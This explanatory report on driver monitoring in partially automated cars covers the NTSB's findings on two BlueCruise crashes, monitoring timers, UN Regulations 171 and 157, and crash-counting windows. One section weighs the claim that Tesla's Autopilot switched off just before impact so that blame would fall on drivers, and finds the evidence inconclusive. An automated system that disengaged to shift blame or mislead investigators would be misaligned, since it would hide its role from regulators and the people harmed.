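The driver in the San Antonio crash of 24 February 2024 could have seen the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds. Interstate 10 runs straight there, with a clear view for about 400 metres, and the road was dry and lit. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Chevrolet that swerved around it was five seconds or more ahead of the Ford, according to its driver, so the NTSB does not think the Chevrolet hid the Honda until the last moment.

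The Ford's driver, who was 44, knew the car well. He had bought it new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He had left a friend's home about half an hour earlier and was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. The car was travelling at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. The car's records show in detail where he looked during the last five seconds.

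| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 29 s | Alert with a chime, after he had looked away for at least 5 s |
| 8 s | A second alert of the same kind |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Eyes on the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Eyes on the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Eyes on the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Eyes on the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Eyes on the central screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | Eyes on the road |

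He looked towards the road for one second out of five. (Elsewhere, the NTSB puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that appears to be the length of his longest single glance.) Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence and issued no alert. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

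At night, a stopped car looks much like a moving one until its image visibly grows, and a driver has little chance to notice that growth in glances this short. During the 0.4-second glance that began 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda's apparent width grew by only an eighth. Traffic was sparse, so the driver also had little reason to expect a stopped car.

The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen were each shorter than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) that the NTSB cites, people driving manually sometimes looked up from a display to find a hazard they would hit in about 2.5 seconds. They responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions after glances of less than 1.1 seconds, but took 2 seconds and crashed more often after glances of more than 1.6 seconds. His longest recorded glance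 at the screen was about 1.6 seconds, but he kept returning to it before he could make sense of the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was his failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and inattention to driving. The car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed. At speeds above 65 mph, its cruise control was not designed to slow for such a vehicle.

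The Honda's position also contributed to the crash. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas.

### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E north through Philadelphia on Interstate 95. Roadworks had narrowed the lanes, and the speed limit had fallen from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, according to the police, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help.

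A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars hit a Toyota Corolla passing in the next lane. The Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car, both died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

Neither she nor the car braked or steered before the impact. The car's combined radar and camera system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of zero out of five. A collision warning may have sounded in the last fifth of a second.

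The bend and slope of the road allowed a clear view of about 160 metres, or five seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes, so it may have blocked some of that view. The board still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin avoiding the Elantra.

The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. It based the estimate on a hospital test done about three and a half hours later. Another test detected the active ingredient of cannabis, but the laboratory's sample had no recorded collection time, so the drug's effect on her is hard to judge.

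The driver had been using hands-free mode for only 86 seconds when she crashed. The car alerted her 26 seconds before the impact because she had looked away for at least five seconds, and it recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds later. Declining vigilance is a poor explanation because 86 seconds is such a short time. She seems to have stopped supervising almost as soon as the car let her take her hands off the wheel.

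In the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system classed the driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The only picture its camera took, two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB believes this was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using another app.

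In November 2024, investigators tested whether the system could have misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road. They had a man sit in a parked Mach-E in her posture and look at a series of points. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways above the wheel, the system classed him as looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly classed him as looking at the instruments.

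The camera faces the driver, so anything between the wheel and the windscreen was out of its view. The software uses the direction of the driver's gaze, which is the same for the road and for a phone held in line with it. This test of one person cannot establish what the Philadelphia driver was doing, but it shows that she could have looked at a phone in that position without getting an alert.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distracted, probably by the phone. It linked the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed, as did Ford's decision not to tie BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limit function. That optional function let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. When it announced its findings on both crashes,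 the NTSB (2026) also criticised the monitoring system for failing to detect glances away from the road.

### A timer that resets and one that adds up

BlueCruise starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road and issues an alert at five seconds. If it detects her gaze on the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally resets. It therefore measures only her latest glance away, not how much she has looked away over the past half minute.

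An alternative is to add up the driver's glances away from the road. One such rule, which the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) uses in its safety ratings, requires an alert once the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The total resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

Suppose a driver looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds, at the road for 0.5 seconds, and keeps repeating this.

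| Time elapsed | Resetting timer | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| 2.0 s | 0 s | 1.5 s |
| 3.5 s | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 4.0 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| 8.0 s | 0 s | 6.0 s |
| 12.0 s | 0 s | 9.0 s |
| 13.0 s | 1.0 s | 10.0 s, so the car issues an alert |

The resetting timer never goes above 1.5 seconds, so the driver could continue like this for an hour without an alert. At 120 km/h, she watches the road for only 250 metres of every kilometre. The accumulating timer alerts her after 13 seconds.

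It is less clear that an accumulating timer would have saved the Honda's driver. The NTSB calculates that the Ford's driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That figure is slightly too high, because it includes the whole glance that led to the alert 29 seconds before the crash, and most of that glance came before the 30-second period. The total therefore covers the last 34 to 37 seconds.

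If we count only the glance before the second alert and those in the last five seconds, the driver looked away for 9 to 12 seconds. Even if he never looked at the road for as long as two seconds between those glances, a ten-second limit would have produced an alert about 2.6 seconds before the impact or none at all. He needed to start braking firmly at least 2.8 seconds before the impact to stop short of the Honda. An accumulating timer could have warned him sooner if he was glancing back and forth for longer, as the NTSB suspects, but the detailed record does not go back far enough to show whether he was.

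A shorter limit on single glances would have made more difference to the timing. If the car had alerted the driver after three seconds instead of five or eight, the second alert would have come 10 to 13 seconds before the impact. However, he did receive an alert at eight seconds, and he looked up and then went back to the screen. When that alert came, he was still about 270 metres from the Honda and could have stopped comfortably.

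### What Euro NCAP and IIHS test

Euro NCAP's criteria for driver monitoring are stricter than the settings in the crashed Fords, as the NTSB describes them.

| Behaviour | The crashed Fords | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short glances | No running total | Alert after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to clear the count | Normally 0.2 s | 2 s for repeated glances |
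| Holding a phone | Not detected near the top of the wheel | Detected in specified positions |

The criteria in the table date from October 2025 and the cars from 2022, so this comparison shows what later systems can do, not that Ford failed a test that existed at the time. The phone positions in the criteria include the areas of the steering wheel between 9 and 11 o'clock and between 1 and 3 o'clock. The Philadelphia driver appears to have held her phone at the very top, between those areas, so a car might meet this part of the criteria and still miss a phone held where hers was.

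In the United States, IIHS published its own test protocol in March 2024. It covers how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and how well it resists attempts to fake hands on the wheel. For a good rating, IIHS also wants alerts to escalate quickly and the automation to stay unavailable for the rest of the drive if the driver ignores them.

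Both organisations test how a system responds to staged behaviour, which is easier to measure than whether it prevents crashes. There is also no agreed measure of a good system, and the NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports reached different conclusions about some of the same vehicles.

In April, the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford recommending that its new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and alert drivers early enough to minimize the time their eyes are off the road. The recommendation does not cover cars already on the road. The NTSB made a similar recommendation to NHTSA for all new Level 2 cars. The board asked Ford to reply within 90 days, by 13 July, and makes such replies public.

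Ford's answers during the investigation mostly concerned the sensors that monitor the road. It said that its balance between missed hazards and false braking was consistent with the rest of the industry. On driver monitoring, the NTSB reports that after an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the driver must look at the road for longer to reset the timer. Ford described such cases as atypical, and the longer requirement did not apply in San Antonio. Ford tells drivers in the owner's manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times, but this does not answer the criticism that the car classed two drivers as attentive when they were not.

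### Whether alerts and lockouts change behaviour

Alerts get drivers to do what the sensor measures. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice told the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected steering torque within two seconds. The Philadelphia driver looked back at the road within three seconds of her alert. But she crashed 23 seconds later, and the San Antonio driver was looking at his screen again within three seconds of his last distraction alert.

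A study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) suggests that this is common. According to the NTSB, drivers in the study, whose system required hands on the wheel, got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some of these warnings may have gone to drivers who were holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. Even so, a driver warned that often can easily come to treat the warning as a routine prompt to tug the wheel.

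Victor and colleagues' track experiment is the strongest evidence that alerts have limited effect. The reminders kept drivers watching the road and holding the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Alerts can change where drivers look more easily than what they believe the car will do.

A lockout makes the automation unavailable to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. This gives her a stronger reason to respond than a chime does, but she can still do just enough to register on the sensor. A lockout might have made no difference in the two BlueCruise crashes, because every recorded distraction alert was at an early stage and both drivers looked up. To catch drivers like these, a car would have to count every alert, including those they respond to.

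Real-world evidence on lockouts is harder to interpret. Tesla introduced its one-week suspensions in the same update as four other changes, so even if crashes clearly fell, it would be unclear how much the suspensions had contributed.

Because warnings have limited effect, the NTSB favours designs that keep the driver involved in the driving. It cites work by Fuchs and colleagues (2024) on systems that yield to light steering and keep the car less precisely centred. Drivers can feel these small imperfections, which discourages them from relying on the car too much. This helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also allows light steering, but drivers don't have to steer in hands-free mode, and neither driver was steering just before the crashes.

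## What the car does when the driver does not respond

A driver who has fainted or fallen asleep will not respond to an alert, however loud. After its last warning, the car must therefore do something that is safe whatever the reason the driver has not responded. She may be unconscious, absorbed in her phone, or watching the road through sunglasses that keep the camera from seeing her eyes.

### Why switching off is a bad last step

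The simplest response is to switch the assistance off. Kia's *Hands-off warning*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a motorway function that does this. The car first displays a message to keep hands on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't, it displays a red steering wheel, sounds a warning and cancels the function.

Switching off steering assistance is a reasonable penalty for a driver who is awake, because she loses the convenience and has to steer. If she is asleep, nobody is steering, and on a motorway bend the car can leave its lane little more than a second later, even if cruise control also switches off. Several unanswered warnings are a poor reason to make the driver steer, because they are good evidence that she can't.

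UN Regulation 171 takes the opposite approach for Level 2 cars. If the driver stays inattentive through the warnings, the car must keep control and bring itself to a safe stop. The manufacturer must also keep the situation controllable when a driver accelerates beyond the speed at which the system may assist, for example by not ending the steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

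### The steps at Level 2

The original text of UNECE Regulation 171 sets separate deadlines for the car to respond when the driver looks away and when the driver lets go of the wheel. The table gives the latest permitted times, measured from the moment the driver does either. A manufacturer can design the car to respond sooner or skip a step.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
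| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that she is watching the road |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Demand that she take control | 13 s | No separate deadline |
| Car begins its stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

The deadlines for the first warnings apply above 10 km/h. A warning to watch the road must add a sound or vibration to the visual signal, unless the car can be sure the driver has seen it. A warning to hold the wheel can be visual only. While a warning is on, the car keeps steering and controlling its speed, but it must not start a lane change because the driver might not be checking the mirrors.

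Five seconds is a long time to look away from the road. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues. In that study, glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study predates modern lane centring, so the figure may not apply to Level 2, but lane centring doesn't help the driver see a hazard that the system has missed.

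The stronger warning must include a sound or a vibration. Up to this point, the driver can end a warning about her eyes by looking back at the road, and a warning about her hands by putting them on the wheel.

The next step is what the regulation calls a direct control alert, an instruction to the driver to take over the steering immediately, or both the steering and the speed, without assistance. A glance at the road is no longer enough, which makes sense because a driver who has ignored two warnings needs to show that she can drive, and a glance shows only that her eyes are open. The car should keep steering until she takes over.

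If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within 10 seconds of the first strengthened warning. Regulation 171 refers to Regulation 79 for the details, where the function is called a Risk Mitigation Function. It is the Level 2 counterpart of a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver must be able to override it, because she may wake up or may have been fit to drive all along.

The last step is a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the assistance back on until she next starts the car. Regulation 171 requires a lockout at least when the driver's prolonged inattention has made the car begin more than one of these stops. Under this minimum rule, a driver who falls asleep once can switch the assistance back on, and the car need not lock her out until it has begun a second stop. A manufacturer could do better by locking the system after the first.

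A lockout blocks the next activation of lane centring, which avoids the danger of switching it off in mid-drive. But a tired driver who wants to get home may carry on without lane centring, and tiredness also makes her steering worse. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings should therefore stay on during a lockout, and the car should prompt her to rest before driving on.

### What the amendments change

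The 01 series, the first major set of amendments to UN Regulation 171, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations notice, 2025). It allows cars to skip the request to put hands on the wheel, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). BMW soon gained approval under the regulation for a hands-off system in its iX3 that uses eye tracking to check the driver (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

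When a car skips the hands-on request, it relies mainly on the driver's eyes to detect that she has stopped supervising. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the council's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that people are being asked to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The two BlueCruise crashes support his concern, because both cars rated their drivers attentive just before impact. An escalation that begins only when the camera detects inattention would not have begun for either driver in those last seconds.

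The countries that apply the UN rules adopted a 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the proposed text, which included better driver monitoring, new warning strategies and wider use of hands-off driving. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the wider uses would bring assistance too close to automated driving. Countries had six months to object before the 01 series became binding. On the same timetable, the 02 series cannot take effect before December 2026.

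GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads as well. France thought this concept belonged only in the 02 series, and China said it did not fit its road classification. The working group has sent an amended version to a vote in November 2026.

### The same ten seconds at Level 3

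UNECE's Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars, and its 01 series of amendments took effect on 4 January 2023. Under the regulation, the activated system is, in UNECE's words, "in primary control" of the car. The car therefore checks that the driver is available to take over, and doesn't warn them just for looking away.

The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, if the driver leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her seat belt. It also checks that she is available by looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn her immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

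After demanding that the driver take over, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not normally stop while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once.

Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 car must begin to stop *at most* 10 seconds after the first strengthened warning, because there may be nobody checking for hazards that the system misses. A driver at Level 3 instead gets *at least* 10 seconds, because she was entitled to look away and needs time to understand what is happening on the road.

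| Duty | Level 2, Regulation 171 | Level 3, Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| What the car checks | That the driver is supervising | That she is able to take over |
| Hazards during the warnings | The car aims to avoid a collision, but the driver remains responsible for responding | The system must keep driving safely |
| Wait before stopping | A maximum | Normally a minimum |
| A limit known in advance | The car informs her in suitable time once it identifies the limit | The car issues its demand early enough to stop before the limit if she does nothing |

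During the Level 3 manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except briefly or after a severe failure. After stopping, it stays stationary unless the driver moves it. A single manoeuvre locks the driver out of the system until she restarts the car.

### China's draft standard

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. The draft would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, with a proposed start in 2027. Carmakers cannot treat these proposals as binding without a final text.

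China was still drafting its own standard in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Its representative told a UN working group that China was following Regulation 171 closely, and he asked for evidence that the regulation's earlier versions had provided enough safety. The head of the UN drafting team replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That reply did not provide the evidence he had asked for, and it leaves China with little evidence for deciding whether to copy the UN's warning times.

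### How far the car travels

The distance a car covers before it stops is its speed multiplied by the length of the warnings, plus its braking distance:

distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) gives 15 seconds of warnings and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 500 metres during the warnings and another 139 while braking, about 640 metres in all. It stops 23.3 seconds after the first warning.

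The next table uses the regulations' time limits instead of 15 seconds. The speed stays at 120 km/h and the braking at 4 m/s², although that braking rate is an assumption for Level 2.

| Case | Time before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, from the first warning about her eyes | 13 s | 572 m |
| Level 2, from the moment she looks away | 18 s | 739 m |
| Level 2, from letting go of the wheel while watching the road | 30 s | 1,139 m |
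| Level 3, from the transition demand, with the shortest normal wait | 10 s | 472 m |

The Level 2 times are maximums, so a manufacturer could shorten these distances by setting shorter times. The Level 3 distance is close to a minimum, since the car may wait longer or brake more gently. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a Level 3 car must therefore issue its demand about 524 metres before the end of its permitted route, in case it has to stop before then.

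A Level 3 car with a sleeping driver could travel much farther. If the car takes 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warns her for 15 seconds and waits another 10 after demanding that she take over, it covers nearly two kilometres before it stops. This is acceptable only because the system is responsible for detecting hazards throughout.

A Level 2 car offers no such assurance. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was in clear view for about 400 metres. If a driver travelling at 120 km/h closed her eyes as it came into view, and her car, like the Ford, did not respond to it, she would hit it after 12 seconds. Regulation 171 would allow her car to wait until 13 seconds after she closed her eyes to demand that she take control, and until 18 seconds to begin its stop.

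Shorter limits would help but would also produce more false alarms and unnecessary stops on motorways. The car can reduce the danger without shorter limits if it slows during the warnings. In the illustration, if it holds 120 km/h for the first 5 seconds and then slows gently, at 1 m/s², for the other 10, it is travelling at 84 km/h when the hard braking begins. It then has about half its original kinetic energy, and the total distance falls from 640 to 518 metres. The driver may also notice the slowing even if she has ignored a chime. If she is attentive after all, the car has only lost some speed, although a driver close behind also needs to notice the slowing.

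### Where the car should stop

The car needs the least from its sensors when it stops in its own lane. It has to keep following the lane and detecting what is ahead. If the lane markings disappear, it has to judge a safe path from something else, such as the road edge or the traffic in front.

A car that stops in its lane to protect an unresponsive driver can be hit from behind. A following driver travelling at 120 km/h who takes 2 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 160 metres to stop. She may not see the stopped car from that far away if it is just past a bend or the crest of a hill. Hazard lights help her recognise the problem, but if her car is partially automated, its software may not respond to a stationary vehicle at all, as happened in San Antonio.

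Stopping on the hard shoulder takes the car out of the traffic but requires more sensors. The car must detect traffic behind and beside it, and may have to cross slower lanes to reach the shoulder. It must also check that there is a shoulder, that it is wide enough, and that no broken-down vehicles or people are on it. If the car misjudges the space, it may stop across two lanes.

Regulation 171's rule for ordinary lane changes shows why the car should cross before it slows much. The rule assumes that a vehicle could be approaching just beyond the range of the rear sensors, at the legal limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. That vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², or come closer than the distance the changing car travels in one second. If v is the changing car's speed and D is how much faster the other vehicle is going, both in metres per second, the clear distance needed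 behind is:

clear distance = 0.4 × D + D² / (2 × 3) + v × 1

The 0.4 is the number of seconds the rule allows before the approaching vehicle starts to brake. It applies if the changing car has detected that vehicle's full width for at least a second while moving sideways, which the rule assumes in this case. Otherwise the figure is 1.4. If the approaching vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h, the results are:

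| Speed of the car changing lanes | Clear distance needed behind |
|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 36 m |
| 90 km/h | 50 m |
| 60 km/h | 87 m |
| 30 km/h | 148 m |

A car whose rear sensors reach 80 metres could cross a lane at 90 km/h but not at 60. If it brakes during the lane change, it needs even more room. The car may not begin a lane change during the warnings, and slowing down then could leave it too slow to cross afterwards, so the slowing should be modest if the car will have to cross a lane.

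Under Regulation 171, a car that can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm, or start them itself, must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a motorway. It should move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane if it can do so safely. Otherwise it stops in its current lane, which is better than swerving into a space its sensors cannot check.

The car has to stop as well as call for help, because the call does not control the car. The call needs a working phone connection and an accurate position, including the direction of travel, so that an ambulance joins the correct carriageway. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that IIHS's ratings in the United States require emergency procedures as well as escalating alerts. A false call wastes the emergency services' time, so a person at a call centre could first try to speak to the driver.

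The car should call the emergency services when it begins its stop. New car models in the European Union must already be able to make such a call automatically, but the trigger is a serious crash. If a driver has a stroke, her car may stop gently without setting off an airbag, and other people may not know she needs an ambulance unless the stop itself triggers the call.

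## Counting crashes that follow a disengagement

Any reported crash rate for partially automated cars depends on which crashes the analyst attributes to the automation. The simplest rule is to count a crash only if the automation was still on at impact, but this would classify many crashes from failed takeovers as manual driving crashes.

A woman in Montgomery Township, New Jersey, was doing her eye make-up while Autopilot drove her Tesla at about 45 mph, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Tesla driver did makeup on Autopilot before crashing into trucks*. Police think she switched Autopilot off by grabbing the wheel as she shifted in her seat. The car veered across the centre line and hit a lorry. Police charged her with reckless driving, which seems fair, but she was driving manually only in the sense that Autopilot was off.

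A driver who takes over inherits the car's speed, position and direction, so the automation still affects what happens for a while after it switches off. If she drives normally for ten minutes, then runs a red light and crashes, the automation probably had nothing to do with the crash. No sharp line separates these cases, so anyone who counts crashes has to choose a time window after the disengagement.

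### Thirty seconds or five

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report such a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The order also covers crashes in which the driver tried to switch the system on but it did not engage.

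In May 2026, after reviewing public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the 30-second window. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the window allows for the time a handover takes and for possible mode confusion. Changing it could also make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has asked for more research on the window.

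Tesla uses a shorter window for the crash rates it publishes. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the last five seconds, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. This includes cases where the driver switched FSD off and cases where it aborted by itself. A "major collision" is one in which the car's airbags or other explosively triggered restraints deploy. (In Tesla's *Safety Score*, which rates customers' driving, the five seconds after a disengagement also belong with assisted driving.)

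An invented crash shows how the rules differ.

| Time before impact | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 s | FSD, travelling at 120 km/h, starts steering into a lane closed for roadworks |
| 8 s | The driver pulls the wheel back, which switches FSD off, and the car spins |
| 3 s | The car comes to rest across the middle lane |
| 0 s | A van hits it, and the Tesla's airbags deploy |

FSD's mistake, the driver's sharp steering and the van driver's late braking all contributed. The next table shows how each rule applies to this crash and to some variations.

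| Version of the crash | On at impact? | Tesla's major FSD collisions | NHTSA's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, FSD off for 8 s | No | Not counted | Reportable |
| FSD off for 4 s | No | Counted | Reportable |
| FSD off for 8 s, no airbags, van driver goes to hospital | No | Not counted | Reportable |
| FSD off for 4 s, no airbags, nobody hurt, car needs towing | No | Not counted | Not reportable |
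| FSD off for 40 s | No | Not counted | Not reportable |

NHTSA's longer window suits its purpose of finding possible defects. Investigators can discard an irrelevant report, but they may never learn of a crash that nobody reports. But a crash rate calculated with a long window includes some crashes that followed a disengagement only by coincidence.

A rough calculation suggests that a longer window adds few crashes by coincidence. Suppose a driver travels at 60 mph and switches the system off every 20 miles. Extending the window from 5 to 30 seconds adds 25 seconds of manual driving, or about 0.4 miles, to every 20 miles of assisted driving, an increase of 2%. Even if manual driving were 2.4 times as dangerous per mile, coincidence would add only about 5% to the crash count. The true figure may be higher because drivers tend to take over in difficult places. But if Tesla's count rose by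 30% with the longer window, the takeovers themselves would probably have caused much of the increase. Tesla could test this by publishing its counts for both windows.

In the detailed analysis from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, 55 crashes followed accidental steering overrides. A five-second window starting when lane centring ended would exclude 12 of them, or 22%.

A window can also unfairly count crashes against the software. In September 2026, Tesla began shipping a feature that can switch FSD on when a frontal collision is imminent, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). If someone driving manually is about to hit a wall and FSD switches on a second before impact, both windows include the crash, although the software did not cause the danger. A useful report would therefore record when the system switched on and off.

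### The sixteen crashes

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (June 2022) described sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. The crashes injured fifteen people and killed one. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

Some readers took this as a sign that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off just before a crash so that the company could blame the driver. Futurism called the finding a bombshell that cast doubt on the crash reports Elon Musk liked to circulate, which supposedly exonerated Autopilot. A company could truthfully announce that Autopilot was off at impact, which would mislead anyone who did not know it had been on a second earlier. But that possibility doesn't show why the software switched off.

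Emergency braking could explain many of the cases. It intervened in about half of the crashes, and it is designed to act late. If Autopilot hands over control whenever emergency braking intervenes, it will usually switch off just before impact.

In other cases, the drivers may have ended Autopilot themselves. Forward collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and a driver who braked in response would have cancelled Autopilot. In the eleven crashes with suitable data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, but NHTSA does not give the same information for the last two seconds, when a startled driver would have been most likely to act. The software may also have detected the obstacle late and disengaged because it had no safe path.

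The average also doesn't show how the crashes differed. If Autopilot stayed on until impact in twelve crashes and switched off three seconds before impact in four, the average would be 0.75 seconds. NHTSA published neither the individual times nor the reason for each switch-off.

Switching Autopilot off within the last second before a crash would not hide the crash from official counts today, because both NHTSA's window and Tesla's would still include it. This is weaker evidence about the designers' original motives than it seems, because twelve of the sixteen crashes happened before NHTSA first issued its order in June 2021. However, the cars' logs still recorded that Autopilot had been on, and investigators obtained them.

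The logs could help test the accusation if they recorded the reason for each switch-off. Investigators could also check near misses. If Autopilot switches off in the same way when emergency braking prevents a crash, an ordinary handover between functions is a much better explanation. Proving intent would probably require Tesla's design documents or testimony from its engineers, and NHTSA's published findings contain neither.

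The findings show that these drivers had no realistic chance to recover after Autopilot switched off. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, but Autopilot was controlling the car for nearly all of that time. In all eleven crashes with data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, and four of those drivers had received no visual or audible alert during their last period of Autopilot use. These crashes should be counted as Autopilot crashes, whatever caused the final switch-off.

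### Crashes that never reach the count

A company can report only the crashes it learns about. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network (telematics), which requires a signal and an antenna that survives the impact. Tesla also misses most minor crashes because it relies on data from those that set off airbags or similar devices. According to NHTSA, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. NHTSA also found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of through telematics, and says the company doesn't learn of every severe crash.

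Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes. They probably miss more crashes than Tesla does, so Tesla can appear worse simply because it has better data. Tesla also has more cars driving more assisted miles. The number of reports from each company is therefore a poor measure of whose system is safer.

NHTSA does not collect the mileage it would need to turn its reports into crash rates, though it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular system. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies.

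Even investigators with access to a company's data cannot always classify a crash. NHTSA excluded 131 of the 956 Autopilot crashes in its analysis, including four fatal ones, as indeterminate. It excluded another 81 because Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged. A report in NHTSA's database is therefore a reason to investigate the cause of a crash, and some of the reported crashes will turn out to have nothing to do with the automation.

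When a crash triggers it, an event data recorder typically saves about the previous five seconds of speed, braking and steering data. That is enough to show whether a driver braked at the last moment, but in the invented crash the recording would start too late to show the driver switching FSD off eight seconds before impact. Investigators would also need the car's longer logs or its video.

The public sees less of these reports than NHTSA does, because a company may ask to keep three parts confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. These parts would most help a reader work out whether the automation contributed to the crash. NHTSA can reject a request, but it must follow federal law on business secrets.

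### Fatal crashes in the autumn 2026 reports

In October and November 2026, several news outlets reported that Electrek had matched fatal crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Tesla had marked four of the crashes "Verified Engaged", which means it had confirmed that Autopilot or FSD was on within 30 seconds of impact.

| Crash | Deaths | What happened | Speed in Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, 31 May | 3 | A Model 3 hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help | 71 mph |
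| Vineland, New Jersey, 22 August | 1 | A Model Y crossed the central reservation and hit an oncoming car | 37 mph |
| El Dorado Hills, California, 12 September | 3 | A Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire | 74 mph |
| Naples, Florida, 30 September | 1 | A Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over | 39 mph |

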